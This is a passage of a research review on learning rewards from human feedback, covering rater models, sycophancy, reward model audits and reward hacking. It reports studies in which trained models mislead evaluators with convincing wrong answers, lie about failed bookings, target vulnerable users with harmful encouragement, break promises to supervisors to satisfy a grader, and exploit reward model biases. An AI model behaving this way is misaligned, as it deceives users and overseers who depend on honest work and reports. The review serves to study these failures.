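Shaheen and colleagues measured feedback but did not fit a reward to it. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) did fit a reward, but to demonstrations from simulated people, who acted in a grid world while mistaken about what each action did. A standard method that assumed they understood the controls failed to learn the right reward. The same method succeeded once the researchers gave it an estimate of the demonstrators' beliefs. Together, the two studies make it likely that real misconceptions lead to wrong rewards, but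 neither fitted a reward to feedback from real people.

### What people judge when they compare clips

When raters compare two short clips, the usual human model adds up the reward collected in each clip and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return. They argue that people look at something else, namely how far the behaviour departs from the best possible play. They call this regret, and when chance plays no part it is

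regret = value at start − (reward in clip + value at end)

The value of a position is the most reward the robot could collect from there on. In an example grid, the robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Both clips below start five steps from the goal and last two steps.

| | Partial return | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot walks towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
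| Robot walks away from it | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the usual model predicts that raters will choose each clip half the time. Under the regret model, the chance of choosing the first clip is σ(4 − 0), or 98%, which is surely closer to what people do.

The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The second car has a lower partial return because of the scrape, but regret ranks it higher because it drove as well as it could. Partial return also rewards luck, so someone who wins the lottery has a high partial return even if buying the ticket was a bad decision. For tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues use a version of regret that ignores luck.

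To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants played a game in which they drove a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned them 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost them 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a dollar or two. They learned these values by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded data from people who failed a test of understanding or preferred to hit a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

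The regret model predicted these choices better, and the rewards it learned led to better driving. With the first batch of data, the usual model led to policies that did worse than moving at random. The researchers then collected a second batch solely to help the usual model, but the regret model still did better. They had also designed the grid so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out. This put the regret model at a disadvantage, because it assumes that people recognise good play. But all the participants had just played the game themselves, and raters who have never done a task may be worse at judging how well someone else does it.

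The usual model also has a problem that doesn't depend on how people behave. In the grid above, suppose we add 2 points to the reward for every step, so that each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. The totals for clips of equal length all rise by the same amount, so the usual model predicts the same choices as before. But the best policy now avoids the goal, because reaching it would stop the points. The usual model can't learn which reward is right, however many such comparisons it gets. The regret model can distinguish the two rewards because the change in the best policy also changes each clip's regret.

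*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but designers fit a reward as if they chose by partial return. In the grid, the fitted reward would be 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, plus an unknown constant. If the constant is 0, the best policy is still to walk straight to the goal, so the misreading does no harm. If it is 1.5, a step forward and a step back earn 1 point in total, so the robot can keep earning points by moving back and forth forever.

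The two models agree if the task involves no chance and both clips start in the same place and run to the end. Finished chatbot answers to the same prompt roughly meet these conditions, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either model. The difference therefore matters most for robots and other systems that people judge from short clips. According to the same paper, partial return is still attractive there because it makes rewards simpler to learn and much existing research builds on it.

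### What people expect of the learner

The regret model assumes that the system will act optimally after the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) suspected that people instead judge a clip by what they think the system can do. For example, someone might approve of a shortcut along a cliff edge only if they think the driver is skilled enough to take it safely.

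Researchers recruited 259 people and assigned them at random to three groups. One group saw a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely. Another saw the car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove the same route legally, but in one clip it drove faster and left less room for error.

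People who saw the video of the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who saw the video of the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash prefers more cautious driving exceeds the chance of the reverse by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

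The evidence is suggestive but not strong. After attention checks and balancing of the groups, only 138 people remained, 46 in each group. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Another possible explanation is that seeing a crash reminds people that driving is dangerous, whoever drives. To check this, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car needed to learn, and had GPT-4 score the answers. People who had seen the crash expressed more concern about the car's safety, which supports the researchers' explanation but does not rule out that the video reminded them of the dangers of driving in general.

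If beliefs affect comparisons, a reward model would treat doubts about the car's skill as a preference for slow driving, and the car would stay slow even after it had learned to drive well. Dandekar and colleagues tested mismatches between raters' beliefs and an agent's actual ability, using simulated raters in a grid with cliffs. An agent that could act without errors earned 7.9 points when raters expected this, and 3.5 when they expected it to act at random half the time. But accurate beliefs did not always produce the best results. When the agent did act at random 10% of the time, it earned 3.1 points with raters who expected no errors and 1.5 with raters who knew about them.

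### A grasp seen from one side

In the robot-hand experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, the evaluators made a mistake because the camera could not show whether the hand was at the object or only in front of it. Placing a hand in front of an object is also easier than grasping it, which probably helped the policy find that solution. A second camera angle could have revealed the mistake.

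This is a single case without a control group, so it doesn't show how often evaluators are fooled, but it does prove that training on human approval can produce behaviour that only looks right. The controlled experiments could not have shown this in the same way, because the researchers created the errors themselves by removing a feature or describing the ground as slippery. Nobody planned the camera trick, which the policy learned because training rewarded whatever the evaluators approved.

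## Studies of people rating language models

Someone rating a chatbot's answer can read all of it, unlike the evaluators who saw a robot hand from only one side. But the text rarely shows whether its claims are true or what will happen to someone who acts on them. A rating therefore records how good the answer seemed to one person at one moment, but training treats it as a measure of the answer's actual quality.

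Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain the choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. The swaps came after the choices, so this doesn't show that the choices were wrong. But participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so many of the choices were probably close calls.

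Random choices between close answers do less harm than ratings that lean consistently one way, for example towards answers that agree with the user.

### Agreement with the user

An assistant is sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in five assistants from three companies and asked whether human ratings encouraged it. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each of 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices in new comparisons with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

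Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24 under Bradley-Terry. Policy training can magnify such a gap. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.1, it would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer over an otherwise equally good disagreeing one by about 11.

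In a second experiment, crowd-workers read a user's misconception and chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. The agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The workers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were not the users who held the misconception, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They had no internet access and probably couldn't tell which reply was true. Experts, or anyone with a search engine, would presumably have done better.

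Ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found some of it in a model before reinforcement learning began. Agreement isn't always a fault either, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they analysed three sets of human choices:

- **HH-RLHF:** crowd-workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request.
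- **Chatbot Arena:** users of an open website voted between answers to their own questions, usually from two different models.
- **Community Alignment:** annotators from five countries chose among four answers, in a project designed to study differences in values.

A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its ratings of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of the 299 answers checked. The table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

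| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters overall have only a weak preference for agreement, and in HH-RLHF it nearly disappears when a moral claim is invalid. Those raters mostly rewarded agreement where it was defensible, but a reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones could still learn to reward agreement everywhere, making agreement a confounder. Chatbot Arena's users, by contrast, favoured agreement more when a moral claim was invalid than when it was contested.

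Different raters might therefore help. But the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the raters, the questions or the instructions matter most.

Two experiments directly varied how much a model's answers agreed with the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used five levels of agreement, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Quality ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirming answers, then fell for the two most sycophantic levels. The results are compatible if people like agreement in moderation. A reward model could then overrate agreement, like the emojis in Dragan's example.

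### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how well people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, using questions with known answers. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

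In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after training.

For question answering, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model, so they simulated one. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

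The model's true correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but people approved of its outputs more often.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
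| Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first experiment, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They must also have rejected more right answers than before, because their errors rose by nearly 16 points while approval rose by only 6.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests and the original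 model's failed them, although the trained model's passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

The results fit the theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened. Training treats an evaluator's approval as meaning that an answer was right, but the evaluator judged only that it looked right after three minutes. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators accept 80% of those and 41% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right 66% of the time. If training raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 65%, the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 55%. Approval becomes weaker evidence of correctness as training goes on, but the assumed model of the evaluator isn't updated to reflect this.

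Misread feedback may not be the whole explanation. The evaluations behind the first reward model came from people who had no time limit, so haste can't have caused its faults. Persuasiveness may have been a confounder for correctness in its training data. When the researchers trained the language model on true correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The reward was therefore at fault in some way, but this test can't distinguish misread feedback from confounding.

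Paying evaluators more would probably change little, because their pay already depended on being right. Evaluators on the question-answering task earned $3 for a right judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers earned $9 for a fully confident right judgement and $1 for a fully confident wrong one. More time would probably help, since the researchers' answer key for the passages came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. Doing this for every answer in training is too expensive. Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with different levels of skill.

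Critics dispute whether ordinary RLHF would have produced these models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported "major bugs" in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They fixed these bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Wen has defended the set-up as realistic, according to a reader's comment on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique.

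The critics agree that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, which they call "clearly true" in another posting of the critique. Their objection does not affect the finding that evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. The experiments still show that a model can get better at convincing motivated people without getting better at the task, but they are weak evidence that standard training has this effect.

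### Ratings before and after the consequences

Even a rater who checks every fact may have to guess how useful an answer will be. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a rating given right after a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and that the assistant has just influenced those expectations.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. In Liang and colleagues' scoring, buying a television without the required feature is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. A suitable purchase is worth up to 1, depending on its price. If the assistant falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true, the shopper expects a value of

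0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest assistant would say that none of the televisions is suitable, and the shopper would expect a value of 0. The shopper therefore rates the lie higher if asked immediately after the conversation. Once the television arrives, the shopper rates the honest answer higher, because the lie turned out to be worth −1.

Liang and colleagues address this by asking for feedback after showing the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next. The simulated outcome depends on the actual products and the user's decision, not on the assistant's claims about them. An inaccurate simulation can still produce bad feedback, but the assistant can't improve the outcome by making the user too optimistic.

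Researchers trained chatbots with either immediate or hindsight feedback, using a language model in place of human raters. With immediate feedback, simulated users became more satisfied during training, but the true value of their decisions fell below zero. Both satisfaction and true value rose with hindsight feedback.

The researchers then gave the trained chatbots to 200 people, half of whom used each version. Participants had to find a product with a specified feature, and they could learn whether a product had it only from the chatbot. They rated the conversation, then buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the conversation again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

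| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. Among people who used the first one, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of their decisions (p = 0.47). Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. It raised the average score on a benchmark for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

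Expert raters would not have solved this problem, because even an expert on televisions can't know an undisclosed resolution without access to the product data. The shopping task was also unusually easy to simulate, since one fact determined whether a purchase was suitable. Advice about a career or a marriage may take years to prove good or bad, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. Their participants were shopping for an assigned feature, so the study does not show how people rate advice about their own lives.

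In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could distort a user's beliefs or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a thumbs up more often than the baseline. But when there were signs that harm had occurred, conversations in which users had handed over judgements or decisions received a thumbs up less often than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The data are observational and come only from people who chose to leave feedback, but they suggest that hindsight changes how real users rate a chatbot.

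### When the users are the raters

Users' reactions are free for developers to collect and closely tied to commercial success. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users would give an answer a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate of these reactions. But the reactions mainly reflected a positive tone, so the developers combined the score with separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

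Users also tell a chatbot about themselves, which lets it learn whose approval is easy to win. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs up and thumbs down from other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, the trained model encouraged drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

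In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then reduced this to 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations. If those 2% approve only when the assistant encourages a harmful habit, and everyone else approves only when it discourages one, an assistant that always discourages the habit wins approval from 98% of users. An assistant that can tell the groups apart wins approval from everyone. The trained model learned to encourage the 2% and behave properly with the rest. The vulnerable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers replaced these hints with other differences.

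A developer could easily miss such behaviour. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training, because those tests didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful advice. Adding safety data to the training mix improved the test scores but barely changed the behaviour, even at 75% of the mix. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

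The simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers told them to, so the study does not estimate how many real people would. It shows only that a model can learn to target such users even if there are few of them. The 2025 ChatGPT update is better evidence about real users. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Replacing users with paid experts should therefore prevent most of the targeting, but it would not stop a model from learning to produce errors that experts also miss.

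### Policies that follow the grader

Training may also teach a policy to work out what earns a high score and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the automatic grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also sided more with the grader against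 users and developers on coding style, although the increase varied between tasks. The experiment involved no human raters and tested the policy, not a reward model. Even a perfect reward model could produce a policy that aims for a high score, as in Friedl and colleagues' case of evaluators who make no mistakes in training. Better raters would then make the policy behave well in training without changing its aim.

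## Audits of trained language reward models

Researchers can also test a finished reward model without collecting new ratings or training a policy on it. They change one attribute of an answer, keep the rest the same, and see whether the score changes. If adding three emojis to an answer raises its score, the reward model rewards emojis, at least in answers like that one.

Unrelated answers differ in several attributes at once, so comparing their scores can't show which attribute the reward model rewards. Long answers may score highly because the model rewards length, or because long answers tend to be more complete. An auditor can distinguish these explanations by padding an answer without adding information and checking whether its score rises.

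Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measure the strength of a bias as the average, over many prompts, of

r(answer with the attribute) − r(same answer without it)

A correct answer should score higher than an incorrect one, so a positive difference isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore count an attribute as a bias only if a separate judge prefers the version without it. They use another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge in place of people.

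Changing only one feature of an answer is difficult. A language model usually writes the altered version, and it may also tidy up the argument when it adds a list. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy asked for minimal edits and used rewriting models from three companies, because models from different companies are less likely to make the same unwanted changes. These precautions cannot guarantee that nothing else changed.

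### Early findings on over-optimisation and length

Two earlier studies inferred the faults of reward models from the policies trained on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can pursue a learned score before its answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to those labels. As they optimised harder for a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, the large model's score followed the curve

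d · (a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

The curve shows the size of the problem but not which attributes the policy exploited. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length was one of them. On WebGPT, a dataset of questions with human ratings, training increased the policy's average answer from 100 to 230 tokens and raised its reward by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the reward rose by only 0.02, so about 98% of the gain came from writing more. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half of the gain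 was unrelated to length.

The WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers. Always picking the longer answer matches their choices 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72. The reward model's most confident predictions followed length, even when they were wrong. The theory predicts this when length is easy to measure and quality is not, and this reward model predicted only 61.5% of the raters' choices correctly.

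### Tests of five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, checked whether such biases persist in newer reward models. They tested three models from the Skywork V2 family, one from AllenAI and an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models led RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that tests whether reward models score good answers above bad ones.

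For the length test, a language model attempted grade-school maths problems many times each. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

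The uncertainty test compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer, on four sets of questions. A third test added a wrong suggestion from the user, using only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one | Long correct solution beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with user's wrong answer |
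|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% on long solutions reflects a bias towards length rather than skill at maths. The four newer models are biased towards short solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the related risk that correcting one bias redirects training towards another.

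A long-winded solution may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it shouldn't score below a wrong answer. The language model that expanded the solutions may have introduced mistakes, which could explain part of the drop. Such mistakes are unlikely to account for AllenAI's 25-point fall, since one of the Skywork models fell only 7.5 points on the same solutions.

On RewardBench 2, all five newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. A developer who saw only those figures might have wrongly concluded that the models favoured length and tried to reduce that preference, even though the models already penalised length in the maths test. The longer answers in the benchmark may be better, or the penalty may apply only to some kinds of answer.

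Hedging a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice maths questions, the benchmark leader chose a hedged correct answer over a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it chose the hedged one in 0.7% of cases, although a reader would be better off with the warning. Preferring the direct answer might be reasonable when both are correct. The test used one stock phrase, so it doesn't show how these models score more specific doubts, such as a note that a source is out of date.

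All five models also rewarded agreement with users' mistakes, though mostly less often than the older model did. Raters tend to favour agreement, so the models may have fitted their choices correctly.

The position of the correct answer also affected how well the models did. The researchers listed four possible answers in a sentence and put the correct one either first or last. The older model did better when the correct answer came last, and the newer ones did better when it came first. For the benchmark leader, the gap was 24.3 points on maths questions, 1.8 on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and zero on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. An audit on a single subject could therefore have found a severe bias or none, depending on the subject.

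In the last test, which concerned style, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with nine others. This indicates how much an answer reads like that model's own writing. The measure correlated weakly with reward, at about 0.1 on average, but the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. This is weaker evidence than the other tests because nobody rewrote an answer in a different style while keeping its content. If one language model's typical answers are also better, a good reward model would produce the same correlation. Simple corrections inside the reward models reduced the biases related to length, hedging and position, but did not resolve those related to agreement and style.

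### Searching for biases automatically

Researchers can only run these tests on attributes they think of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had language models propose the attributes instead, and used the method on the same benchmark leader, Skywork's Llama-based model:

1. Several language models answer questions on a topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model sees the answers and scores, and suggests attributes that are more common in high-scoring answers. Its instructions don't mention biases, so that it won't just list well-known ones.
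3. A rewriting model adds or removes each attribute, and the reward model and the judge compare the two versions.
4. The search keeps the attributes that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, asks for variations on them and repeats the test.

The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate attributes in seven of them. On new questions, the reward model significantly favoured ten of these attributes and the judge significantly disliked the same ten.

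The strangest feature the reward model favoured was three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident. One sampled answer contained a typing error, so the language model first suggested spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalised. It then tried doubled words, which scored even lower, and then extra spaces, which raised the score. In the last round, triple spacing added about 0.4 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a 60% chance of being preferred to the same text with normal spacing. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

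When users asked about events that never happened, the reward model also favoured answers that quoted a named official or agency without a citation. The researchers then tested a broader attribute, invented details that are false but not obviously so. These raised the score by 2.5 points, equivalent to a 93% chance of being preferred. The researchers suggest that rewarding such details may partly explain Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF makes models more convincing.

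Some of the other confirmed biases are debatable. For example, many people would welcome a response that suggests a mental health professional to a conspiracy believer who finds the topic distressing, or one that adds a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour to a platform or the police. The researchers removed candidates they did not consider undesirable, but what counts as undesirable still depends on their judgment and that of one language model.

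A preference can also be sensible in one setting and not in another. Lists made no difference to the score on a broad mix of prompts but added 2.3 points in how-to guides, where readers often want them. Emojis lowered the score by 2.2 points on the broad mix, so training a policy on this reward model would not encourage the emoji-filled answers in Dragan's example.

The search can miss biases. In a separate test, the researchers planted known preferences, and the language model usually suggested the right attribute only if some sampled answers had it and others did not. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes another automated search that used 50 pairs of answers to find six suspected biases in a different reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They included redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. If the last suspicion is right, a reward model may give higher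 scores to uncertainty expressed as a percentage, even though other reward models penalise a plain "I'm not sure".

### Where a bias comes from

Audits show what a reward model rewards but not why. The penalty for hedging, like a chatbot's confident tone, could come from misread feedback, a confounder in the training data, or the language model that the developers started with, and the same test result fits all three.

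*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that reward models favoured answers with exaggerated features, such as jargon or vagueness, in more than 60% of controlled pairs. It describes the link between these biases and flaws in the training data as poorly understood. Researchers can trace a bias to its source only by comparing reward models whose training differs in a known way.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how the starting model affects a reward model's values. They used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word and word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary as a reply. In earlier work, members of the group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and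 the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

The new study used ten reward models and 54 variations of the question. Psychologists distinguish words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", from words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The language models they were built from showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

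Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In their other runs, the gap closed after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after that many comparisons.

The two reward models learned from the same labels, so confounded or misread labels cannot explain this gap. The comparisons probably contained little evidence about love and freedom, so training left much of each starting model's ranking in place. It is hard to say which ranking is wrong, since people disagree too. But a model of human preferences should not rank love and freedom differently depending on whether it started from Llama or Gemma.

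One-word answers are an unusual test, although the group's earlier searches for high-scoring longer answers gave similar results. The starting model may affect other biases as well. Skywork's Llama-based model had the 24.3-point position gap on maths questions, while its Qwen-based model, which is the same size and came from the same training pipeline, had a gap of 7.5 points.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) instead compared two OpenAssistant reward models, only one of which was trained on the HH-RLHF preference data. GPT-4 labelled the texts in that dataset for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward score. Eloquence added 1.40 points in the model trained without HH-RLHF and 0.81 in the model trained with it, so the preference for eloquence did not come from that dataset. Harmlessness added −0.85 points without HH-RLHF and 2.09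 with it, as the developers intended. These estimates are less secure than the results of a controlled change, because the regression can adjust only for the 19 labelled features.

The trained model still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs. Some of these disagreements may come from labeling errors. Among pairs that both reward models got wrong, GPT-4's labels matched the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% among pairs that both got right.

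### Whether a policy would exploit it

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that the biases they found do no harm in policy training if the policy never produces the favored attributes. Under the formula for the best policy with the usual penalty, a bonus of 0.4 points makes triple-spaced answers about 55 times as likely relative to other answers when τ = 0.1. If the starting policy writes one such answer in a billion, they remain too rare to matter, and the policy would probably never produce one during training to be rewarded. Invented details are much more common to begin with, and their bonus is six times as large.

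To study which biases a policy does exploit, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the biases themselves. Their grader was a language model that scored answers against a written rubric, not a reward model fitted to human comparisons. A second language model added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature:

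score = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Recording the two parts separately let them see when the total kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on two tasks with four planted preferences, one at a time. The table gives the training step when exploitation began. The number in brackets is the odds of the feature in successful answers divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones, measured over the first 60 steps.

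| Planted preference | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 (1.02) |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |
| A particular layout | 301 (0.86) | Not exploited |

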